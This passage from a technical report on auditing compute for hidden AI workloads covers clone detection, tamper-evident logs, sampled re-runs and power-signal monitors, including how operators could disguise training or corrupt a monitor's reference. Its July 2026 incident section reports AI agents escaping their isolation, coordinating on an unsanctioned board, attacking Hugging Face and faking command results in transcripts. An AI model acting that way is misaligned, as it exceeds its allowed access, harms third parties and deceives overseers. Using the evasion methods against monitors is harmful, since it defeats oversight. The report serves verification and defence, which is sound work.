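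Counters inside the enclave don't necessarily solve this. In *No Forking Way*, Briongos, Soriente and colleagues (2023) added a counter to BI-SGX, a data-analysis system, that was meant to give every stored item a different number. They then attacked the system by running two copies, letting both advance the counter, and only then letting both read it, so each copy stored a different item under the same number. An auditor who relies on an enclave to number its own jobs could have the same problem.

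Proof of Luck, a blockchain application in the survey, claims every hardware counter on the machine when it starts, so a second copy can't get the counters it needs. No other application on that machine can use them either.

CloneBuster, built by Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, uses the cache to detect copies of an enclave. Each copy monitors the same 16 groups of cache lines. On the test processor, each group had 16 lines. If each copy fills 12 of them, two copies need 24, so they keep pushing out each other's data. A classifier then uses a series of fast and slow reads to classify whether another copy is present.

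They tested it on one Intel Xeon processor with 64 GB of memory. The table gives their results for a simple threshold classifier with 12 lines filled, first with the machine quiet and then with it also running OpenCV, an image-processing program.

| Readings per decision | Quiet: copies missed | Quiet: false alarms | OpenCV: copies missed | OpenCV: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
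| 16 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| 256 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4 per cent. An auditor would run the test many times, so even low false-alarm rates would produce repeated false alarms. At one decision a minute, a rate of 0.2 per cent means about three a day, and 2 per cent means about 29. The auditor would have to wait for several positive results in a row before acting.

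CloneBuster can also allow a set number of copies and raise an alarm when one more appears, by having each copy fill fewer lines. If each fills six, two copies fit in 16 lines and a third does not. If someone adapted the method to CVMs, an operator could declare two instances of a CVM and let the auditor check that there isn't a third.

CloneBuster would not find a hidden model in different software. It recognises a copy because both copies follow the same rule for choosing cache lines, and its classifier is designed to ignore everything else on the machine, including some activity that a completeness auditor would need to detect. Briongos, Soriente and colleagues say they designed CloneBuster to resist a compromised operating system but not a malicious cloud provider, which might misreport the type of processor. They leave open whether an attacker could avoid detection by interrupting the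 copies at carefully chosen times.

An observation by Briongos, Soriente and colleagues could help with a different problem, a hypervisor that pauses the audited CVM to run something else. CloneBuster measures time with a program that only counts. When the researchers made other programs share its processor core, the count stopped rising between readings. Similar programs on all the CVM's cores could record every pause, and the auditor could add up the lost time and treat it as unaccounted for. The programs would need a clock that the hypervisor can't slow down, because a counter that stops with the rest of the CVM can't record the pause. Ordinary interruptions would also add to the total, so an honest operator would never get it down to zero.

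### Trying the tests on the example host

Of these tests, only those by Monfared and colleagues have been run beside large language models, on one GPU at a time. Monfared and colleagues describe no trials in confidential mode, on a server with eight linked GPUs, or with a second model running beside a declared one. Both cache studies used ordinary processors, and neither involved CVMs.

An auditor could fill much of this gap with positive controls on the example host. At times unknown to the testers, a colleague would start the 100 GB model, then the 50 GB version, and then one that streams its weights from system memory. The testers would also need to run only the declared model for a long period to learn how often heavy traffic causes false alarms. If they caught all 29 of 29 hidden runs, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the tests catch at least 90 per cent of such runs.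 The claim would apply only to the ways of hiding that the colleague had tried.

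## Keep activity logs in which omissions show

The tests in the previous section can detect a second model only while it is running. To learn what the example host did one night last week, the auditor needs records, and the operator usually keeps them.

An operator can falsify a log by altering a record, such as by changing a job's start time or model name, by deleting a record, or by preventing the logging software from writing one. Standard techniques detect alteration and deletion very reliably, but they don't detect that a record was never written. A second CVM would probably be missing from the log for this reason, because the hypervisor can start it without notifying the logger.

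### Making changes and deletions visible

The simplest protection is to number the records. If record 41 disappears, the auditor sees a gap between 40 and 42. But the operator can avoid leaving a gap by renumbering the later records or deleting only the newest ones.

In a hash chain, each log record's hash also covers the hash before it, as in the TDX registers described earlier. If the operator changes record 40, its hash and every later hash change. However, an operator who controls the log can recalculate the chain from record 40 onward, so others can detect the change only if someone else already holds one of the original later hashes.

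A hardware counter protects against an operator who restores an old copy of the log. Security chips such as the TPM can hold counters that software can raise but never lower. The logger raises the counter by one for each record and stores the chip's signed reading with that record. If the operator restores yesterday's backup, the last record might be numbered 812 while the chip's counter reads 840, so the auditor knows 28 records are missing. Two copies of a logger could still end up with the same number, as in the attack on BI-SGX described earlier.

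A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. Suppose the host ran four jobs, A, B, C and D:

1. The logger hashes each job's record, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes them in pairs, so that ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d), where H is the hash function.
3. It hashes the results to get the root, H(ab, cd), and sends the root to the auditor.

A month later, the auditor asks about job C. The operator supplies C's record and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root from a month ago. If they match, C was in the log in exactly this form. The auditor learns nothing about the other jobs except the two hashes, which matters to an operator with confidential customers. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million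 records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

These measures protect a record only once someone outside holds a hash that covers it. The operator might send a new root every hour to the auditor and to a public transparency log. If it then gave a regulator a different version of the log, the regulator could discover this by comparing roots with the auditor. The operator can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last root. The roots should arrive on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has run, so that a missing one is a warning. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on a similar effect, since an operator who disabled the monitors in its design would also stop the flow of hashes to the auditor.

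| Method | Altered record | Record deleted from the middle | Newest records deleted | Record never written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Missed | Caught, unless the operator renumbers | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain that only the operator holds | Caught, unless the operator recalculates it | Caught, unless the operator recalculates it | Missed | Missed |
| Hardware counter | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
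| Chain hash or Merkle root held outside | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |

### Why a perfect log can still be incomplete

Two hosts could run the same declared jobs throughout September while one of them also runs a hidden CVM at night that never contacts the logger. Both hosts would produce the same records, hashes and counter readings, so the auditor could not tell from the log which host it came from.

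Building the logger into the audited software helps, but it covers only that software's runs. Gloria Z suggests that the approved program could record details of every run, including the computing it used, and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. An attestation would then show that the program can't answer a prompt without logging it. However, the second CVM could run a different program that lacks the logger.

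### Matching records from separate systems

A hidden job still uses resources, and other systems keep records of those resources for their own reasons. A data centre usually has at least five such sources:

- the job scheduler, which records who asked for which GPUs and when;
- the GPU driver, which can record the programs that used a GPU;
- the storage system, which can record the files that each server read;
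- network equipment, which counts the data going in and out;
- the billing system, which records what customers or departments owe.

The auditor takes an entry from one of these sources and looks for the declared job that explains it, as accountants do when they search for unrecorded debts.

Agreement between two sources is weak evidence if one is derived from the other. Many billing systems calculate charges from the scheduler's log, so a job missing from the log would also be missing from the bills. The same problem arises if one administrator can edit both the log and the bills.

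Each source also has its own gaps. The driver for a GPU assigned to a CVM runs inside that CVM, so a hidden CVM would keep its driver log in its own encrypted memory. A hidden model that serves the operator's own staff may never generate a bill. A storage log won't show weights that the operator keeps on the example host's own drives, which have room for hundreds of copies of the 100 GB model. I'd rely most on storage and network records that another company keeps, because the operator would need that company's help to change them.

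### One day on the example host

The eight GPUs provide 192 GPU-hours a day. Suppose the operator's declaration for 14 September accounts for all 192, and the auditor compares it with records from a storage company, the network equipment and the billing system.

| Time | Declared use | What the other records show | GPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–20:00 | Serving the declared model | Steady traffic and customer charges | 160 | Matched |
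| 20:00–20:30 | Idle | No activity | 4 | Not verified |
| 20:30–23:30 | Evaluation batch | Test data read at the start, results saved at the end | 24 | Matched |
| 23:30–24:00 | Audited CVM shut down for an update | 100 GB file read at 23:41 | 4 | Unexplained |

The auditor has matched 184 GPU-hours, which leaves a residual of eight GPU-hours, or 4.2 per cent of the total. The idle half hour stays in the residual until there is proof that the GPUs were idle.

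The auditor follows up on the file read at 23:41 because the scheduler lists no job at that time and the driver log inside the audited CVM stops at 23:30. But the hypervisor's log shows that an engineer started a second CVM at 23:40, assigned all eight GPUs to it, and shut it down at 23:55. The engineer says it was a quick test of a new model. The auditor asks for the file, confirms that its size and hash match the storage company's record, and re-runs the test to see whether it produces the outputs the engineer saved.

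If the operator was merely careless, the auditor can add the test to the declaration as two GPU-hours and reduce the residual to six. If the company is dishonest, all eight GPU-hours stay in the residual, because only the hypervisor's log shows that the second CVM stopped at 23:55. In either case, the test exceeds the example claim's allowance of 26 seconds a day at full speed, unless the auditor can show that the GPUs were mostly idle during those 15 minutes.

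That allowance also requires precise clocks. If the scheduler rounds times to the nearest minute, a single start time can be off by 30 seconds, more than the allowance for the whole day.

Many discrepancies will be harder to explain than this one. *A system overview* points out that a failed check doesn't reveal whether the cause was cheating, a flipped bit or a fault in the checking software. An agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every fault as cheating, but the checks will stop deterring cheating if the operator can dismiss every failure as a malfunction. The paper recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common. Both sides should also agree in advance on stages of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

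### Re-running a sample of the jobs

Matching can show that something ran at the declared time, but not that it was the declared job. To check that, the auditor can re-run the job and compare the results. Re-running every job would take roughly as much computing as the original work, so the auditor would choose jobs at random.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a system of this kind. Devices at the edge of a data centre hash all its traffic, the operator stores the data behind the hashes, and the auditor later challenges a random selection. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

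1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance hardly depends on the size of the log. If a month has a million requests, 3,200 checks would cover about 0.3 per cent of them.

The chance of detection is much lower when only a few records are false. If ten records in the million are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one of them only about 3 per cent of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cheater's best strategy is to tamper with as few pieces of work as possible. An operator might therefore put all its false GPU-hours into one large job. The auditor can counter this by selecting jobs in proportion to their declared GPU-hours, so that a job with a tenth of the hours has a one-in-ten chance of selection on each draw.

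The operator must commit to every record before learning which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could run only the selected jobs honestly. Jin and colleagues add that checks during a long training run can reveal how the auditor tends to choose records, so they prefer to wait to check until the operator has committed to all of them.

Sampling tests whether the listed records are accurate. It provides no direct evidence about missing records, because the auditor draws every sample from the list.

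Re-running jobs does help indirectly, by exposing the overstated declarations described earlier. The evaluation batch on 14 September held the GPUs for three hours, and its records matched. Suppose the auditor re-runs it on an identical server and it finishes in two and a quarter hours, or 18 GPU-hours. The other six declared GPU-hours are unexplained and could have gone to a second model inside the audited CVM. They raise the day's residual for a dishonest company from eight GPU-hours to 14.

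An operator could try to prevent this by giving the auditor a deliberately slow version of the code, so that the re-run takes the full three hours. The auditor therefore needs to confirm through the attestation that this is the version that ran. If it is, it occupied the GPUs for that long, although slow code may leave part of each GPU free.

### Why replays rarely match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

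GPUs split long sums among many processors, and the order in which the numbers are added can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the other requests handled at the same time. A different order usually changes the result only slightly. But if two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that word may differ too. Models also often select words partly at random, so the auditor needs a record of the random numbers used.

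The auditor can accept results that nearly match, but a cheater can then hide changes within the tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues leave precise replay out of their design and cite other research on how operators might exploit these variations.

Jin and colleagues measured the mismatch and the overhead. Their system, AFTUNE, lets a customer check how a cloud company trained and ran a model without seeing the model's weights. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and gives the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer later selects blocks at random, and a processor enclave recomputes them.

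The saved data must match its hash exactly, while the recomputed numbers only have to be close. This worked for training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. But when checking a model's answers, the errors in bfloat16 were so large that an attacker could exploit the tolerance. A 32-bit format made the errors roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but its numbers take up twice as much memory.

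Keeping the evidence increased training time by 11 to 36 per cent on two language models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the settings that slowed the larger model least, each block took about two minutes to check. The company also had to save 179 GB for every 128 seconds of training, which would fill the example host's data drives in about six hours. The company could delete data after the auditor had finished with it, or save less and recompute more.

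### The July 2026 incident

An operator may fail to declare activity because it doesn't know about it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

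OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, describes when the company learned of this. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The link became clear only when the companies compared the records they had collected separately.

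OpenAI had records of some of the activity well before July, but nobody had put the evidence together. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and found another improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

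The comparison with a hidden model is imperfect because OpenAI knew that it was running these tests and could have declared them in good faith. The agents were working inside scheduled jobs, so the GPU-hours would presumably have balanced, and a reconciliation like the one for 14 September would probably have missed the problem. Hugging Face's records revealed it.

### What the investigators received

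Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to judge whether the records they received were complete.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also supplied 1.2 million entries, consisting of messages and files, from the main message board. Checking the transcripts for accuracy would not have shown how much activity they left out, but the board allowed METR to pick messages at random and search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent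 of the activity.

OpenAI then searched more broadly for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR sampled another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to a likely agent, but could not trace the last one. If agents missing from the transcripts had written 5 per cent of the messages, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of finding one or none of theirs in a sample of 100. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts lacked some of an agent's actions, METR estimated that they captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

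The sample could test only messages on that board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR's scans suggested that this was a small minority of the total. The transcripts also lost some activity when the agents' working environments reset. METR estimates this loss at 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board.

Agents had also altered some of the evidence by faking command results in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it acknowledges that it could have missed subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack, agents had gained enough access that they could feasibly have edited it. METR thought significant changes unlikely but could not rule them out. An outsider holding hourly Merkle roots could have determined whether anyone had changed the older messages, provided that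 the agents couldn't also tamper with the logger.

Even nearly complete records were hard to use. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on AI agents to read most of them, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of those agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

OpenAI now plans to monitor user access, networks and control systems in the same way across all its research environments, and to add sensors to the host machines. That would give an auditor more sources to compare, but OpenAI would keep all of them itself.

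## Compare the declared work with power and other physical signals

Even a job that appears in no log draws electricity. An auditor who meters a server's power supply gets a record that the operator's software can't edit. Baker and colleagues list three signs of large undeclared use that physical measurements might reveal: declared jobs run slower than they should, the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the signal's detailed pattern differs from what those jobs should produce.

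### Checking whether the energy adds up

Every operation uses energy, so a reading of a GPU's total energy use gives an upper limit on how many operations it could have performed. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies a great deal with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much hidden work even a perfect power meter would fail to exclude on an Nvidia A100:

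hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work uses 42 per cent of an A100 GPU's peak speed in 16-bit numbers. Measured operations in that format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, so the declared work could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. An operator who runs it with the least energy can use the other 143 watts for something else. The GPU's overhead adds about 41 watts of uncertainty, partly because an idle A100 draws more power just after heavy work than when cold. The hidden operations that need the least energy, on 8-bit numbers, use 0.51 picojoules each, so the combined 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the GPU's peak speed in the declared format. This ratio can exceed 1 because the GPU handles 8-bit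 numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This worst case is pessimistic. Perhaps no real schedule can reach every extreme at once, and the operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. But when Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of honest and cheating jobs that used the same energy, they hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity.

The bound tightens from 1.16 to 0.34 if the auditor re-runs the declared work, measures its energy use, and knows the clock speed at which the operator's GPU ran. No method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use, and without it the bound stays near 1. If the auditor knows the clock speed and can also assume that the GPU was warm and that the hidden work resembled one of two realistic language-model workloads that the researchers measured, the bound falls to 0.059.

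Even a margin of 5.9 per cent, if it carried over to the example host's GPUs, would be far too wide to detect the hidden model. Answering one conversation at a time, that model needs only about 0.01 per cent of the host's operations, roughly 600 times less than the margin. Its share of the power would probably be higher, because reading weights from memory uses much of its energy. If it drew 1 per cent of the server's maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts, in line with its share of memory bandwidth, it would add about 100 watts. But the researchers' readings from an idle A100 ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. If eight idle GPUs each varied that much, their combined power draw could vary by more than 260 watts.

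A power meter is much more useful when the GPUs are supposed to be idle. In the reconciliation for 14 September, a power trace that stayed at the idle level would have supplied most of the missing proof for the idle half hour. Even without the hypervisor's log, a trace would also have shown the second CVM's run at 23:40 and whether the GPUs were busy for all 15 minutes. The meter would need to take a reading at least every second or so, because the example claim allows only 26 seconds a day at full speed.

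### Classifiers and signature checks

While the declared model is running, the auditor has to examine the signal's pattern as well as its total. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this.

To build a classifier, the auditor collects labelled recordings of permitted and forbidden work, usually made on chips other than the operator's, and trains software to tell them apart. An alarm means the signal resembles forbidden work. The classifier may fail if the operator's chips or software differ from those used for the recordings, or if the operator uses a disguise the auditor didn't anticipate.

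With a signature check, an inspector gets temporary access to the code on the operator's machine, confirms that the machine is running only permitted work, and records the signal. If later measurements depart from this reference, the inspector reviews the code again. Such a departure means only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work.

A signature check suits a completeness audit better because the auditor doesn't have to guess what the operator might hide. Its weak point is the reference, because the auditor has to record every kind of declared work while the operator controls the machine. Baker and colleagues propose a mixed approach in which the auditor records the permitted work on separate hardware. This prevents the operator from corrupting the reference, but signatures recorded on one machine then have to be valid on another.

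### Classifiers that look for training

Most tests so far have used classifiers to detect training. A training step runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Answering a query takes only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as answering queries.

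In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier uses two random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). The first distinguishes AI jobs from non-AI jobs, and the second distinguishes training from inference (answering queries). The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models left out of its training data. The weight update in training was especially easy to recognise because it is brief and draws less power than the steps around it.

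They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the four, and between 48 and 88 per cent for the hardest. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the weight update raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

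Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPU's own sensors instead of a probe. They read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

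Rahman and Tajdari went further than the other studies in testing operators who adapt. Over five rounds, they designed new disguises against the latest classifier and then retrained it. In the last round, the evader could inspect the classifier's workings and escaped it up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on some of that round's disguises, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of those it had not seen. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training runs that used several GPUs, because the traffic between GPUs provided more evidence.

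A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for power that rises and falls about once a second as many GPUs compute together and then exchange results. Their software follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The best disguise they found hid up to 73 per cent of the recordings, but over a full day they still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

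All of the power data in that study came from a simulation. A real data centre may also run legitimate jobs with a similar rhythm, such as bulk evaluations, or use batteries that smooth out its power draw. A large enough battery between the GPUs and the meter could erase the signal, in which case the auditor would need a meter between the battery and the GPUs.

### A signature check on one H200

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a signature check with a current probe. Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check based on signals measured outside the chip. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current on a single H200. Every AI job used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

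The check works as follows:

1. Software divides the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, such as how its variation is spread across frequencies. None depends on the overall size of the current.
2. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, learns from recordings of declared work. It gives each new window a score that rises as the window becomes less like them.
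3. A separate set of declared recordings fixes the threshold, at the level that 95 per cent of their windows fall below.
4. The monitor scores a new window every second, and starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The isolation forest was fitted without any examples of training, but the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows that contained hidden training. Kimpson tried five kinds of disguise. The closest to a second model sharing the machine was training run as a second process beside the declared inference. The check flagged every window of that case, but Kimpson recorded only three such runs and used them while developing the method.

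On a separate test day, training alternated with declared inference in episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, though this count includes 47 that began with an alarm already on. For the rest, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The hidden run that most resembled declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Resampling the calibration recordings moved the threshold as high as 0.641. Signals also change from day to day, so an auditor should record the reference over several sessions. In a rougher test, comparison with a reference made from about four minutes of one session flagged 29 per cent of token generation from other days.

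None of Kimpson's disguises adapted to the detector, and they did not include the one that had most often defeated the earlier classifiers. The results of Rahman and Tajdari suggest that an operator who could study the detector would be better at evading it.

Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's existing classifiers on the new recordings. The basic version completely missed the hardest of the three side-by-side runs. The version trained on disguises caught all three, but it also flagged all of the declared prompt-reading as training. The comparison is rough because the equipment differed and Kimpson's reconstruction was less accurate than the original. But an auditor could not have predicted either failure from the published accuracy figures alone.

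### Loud and silent failures

The reference consists of the recordings used to train the isolation forest and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson deliberately damaged each set and found that the check could fail loudly or silently. A loud failure raises alarms on declared work, so the auditor knows that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training but, like a working monitor, raises no alarms on declared work.

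If an inspector records the declared model generating tokens but forgets to record the machine sitting idle, the check treats idleness as undeclared. In Kimpson's test, it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. These false alarms make the monitor useless, but they also make the problem obvious to everyone.

If the inspector puts idle recordings in the threshold set but not in the learning set, the monitor fails without warning. The isolation forest still gives idle recordings high anomaly scores, which raise the threshold above the scores for training, and a monitor set up this way missed all 188 episodes.

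An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the inspector records the reference. In Kimpson's data, 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, about 5 per cent of the threshold set, were enough to hide the hardest side-by-side run completely.

A positive control, in this case a run of known training, can expose some of these failures.

| Fault in the reference | Effect | Failure | Does a control run of ordinary training expose it? |
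|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time missing from both parts | Almost constant alarm when idle | Loud | No control needed |
| Idle time only in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | Silent | Yes, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the control |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | Hardest side-by-side run missed | Silent | No, the monitor still flagged over 99% of the control |
| Full training makes up 7% of the learning set | Other full training missed | Silent | Yes, if the control is also full training |

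In the last case, the monitor still flagged every window of lighter training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. An auditor who used that training as the control would have concluded that the monitor was working.

Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work might. Ordinary training looks so different from inference that even a badly weakened monitor can flag it. The auditor also has to ensure that nothing undeclared runs during the reference recording. This is itself a completeness problem, but it is limited to a few hours that inspectors can watch closely.

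### A hidden model that only answers queries

None of these studies tested whether a monitor can detect an undeclared model answering queries beside a declared one. Gargiulo and Kulp treated all inference as a single permitted category, and Rahman and Tajdari tried only to distinguish training from everything else. In the simulated data centre, the researchers set their alarm using inference as the normal activity. All three would have counted a second model that served queries as normal. The energy bound covers hidden work of any kind, including inference, but it is too loose to help.

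A signature check could in principle flag a second serving model, since it flags anything unlike the declared work. In the closest available test, Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the reference, and the check flagged every window of prompt-reading. But prompt-reading is limited by how fast the GPU computes, while token generation is limited by how fast it reads memory. Two models that are both generating tokens share the same limit, so their signals may be much more alike.

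There is some evidence that different models leave different traces. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that identified families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. It used very detailed performance counters, and collecting them made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, which would be impractical on a working server.

An undeclared copy of the declared model would be harder still to detect, because its signal should look just like the permitted one. Kimpson's check also accepts any of the declared activities at any time. If the operator declared an idle night and ran the declared model instead, the check would probably raise no alarm. The auditor could catch this by keeping a separate reference for each activity and comparing the signal with the one for the scheduled activity, or by checking the power meter. Neither method would help if the copy ran while the original was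 serving customers.

An auditor could fill this gap by adding a probe to the positive controls suggested earlier for the example host, with a second copy of the declared model as the last and hardest case. The reference would have to cover several days of the declared model running alone, under light and heavy traffic, with short and long prompts. If the monitor missed the hidden models, the auditor could still use it to look for training but couldn't cite a lack of alerts as evidence against a hidden serving model.

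Both current-probe studies used an H200 that plugs into a slot and has its own power cable. The example host's GPUs are modules on a shared board without such cables, so the auditor would have to find another place to measure and adapt the equipment to it. Kimpson didn't test one probe on several GPUs at once, or a server whose declared work covers many models.

### False alarms across many GPUs

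If every GPU raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the eight GPUs in the example host would produce about 22 a day, and a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce over 1,100 an hour. If each alarm took an inspector ten minutes to clear, the data centre would need about 190 inspectors on duty at all times.

The true false-alarm rate on a busy server could be much lower or much higher. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm came while it was idle. Kimpson monitored only 0.475 hours of declared token generation. There were no false alarms in that period, but it was too short to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, the example host would produce about 1,200 false alarms a day.

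Recording for longer solves this. When a test produces no false alarms, the 95 per cent upper bound on the hourly rate is about 3 divided by the number of hours. To show that the example host would have fewer than one false alarm a day, the auditor would need about 576 GPU-hours of declared work without a false alarm. That takes three days with a probe on every GPU.

The classifiers have the same problem. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of about 3 per cent applied to each 30-second window, their classifier would wrongly flag roughly 700 windows a day on the example host. Many would probably be consecutive, so the auditor could group them into fewer alarms.

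Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The signature check also can't identify what ran. It gave ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI work similar scores, and was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI jobs. The auditor would have to look for an explanation in other records, such as a hypervisor log showing that a second CVM started at the same moment.

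### On-chip counters or outside probes

Nvidia's GPUs already have on-chip counters, and reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the work. The counters also measure things that a current probe can't, including how much memory is in use. If the auditor could trust that figure, it would immediately reveal the 100 GB model being loaded into the example host's free memory, unless the declared software had already reserved the space.

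The operator's software reads the counters and passes on the values, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed reports that can't be replayed, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that the necessary protections don't exist yet. Comparing the reported power with an outside meter is a partial check, because an operator who faked the power counter would have to make the false values match the meter. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison with a smart plug for 49 jobs on a desktop computer.

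Performance counters, which confidential mode disables, can also reveal secrets. Rahman and Tajdari used coarser readings, which they consider safe for privacy. An auditor would still have to confirm that those readings are available in confidential mode and that the operator agrees to their release.

With an outside probe, the auditor owns the sensor, and the operator can change the signal only by changing what the GPU does. But someone has to install and protect a probe on each GPU. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on hardware that would make AI use verifiable, warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate an added monitor from the chip than a built-in one. They suggest sealing the chip and monitor together in a tamper-evident enclosure.

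Outside probes can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals revealed a model's design, its weights and users' text. An operator who uses an enclave to protect a model's weights would have good reason to refuse a probe that might expose them. Recording fewer readings may reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp took about ten million readings a second, but keeping only one in every 256 barely affected their classifier. They did not test how much the remaining readings would still reveal about the model.

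## Record everything that enters and leaves

A hidden model that answers queries is of little use if nobody can send it requests or receive its answers. An auditor can therefore record everything that crosses a boundary around the hardware and ask the operator to explain it, instead of looking for the model. The residual is then measured in bits of unexplained information rather than in computing.

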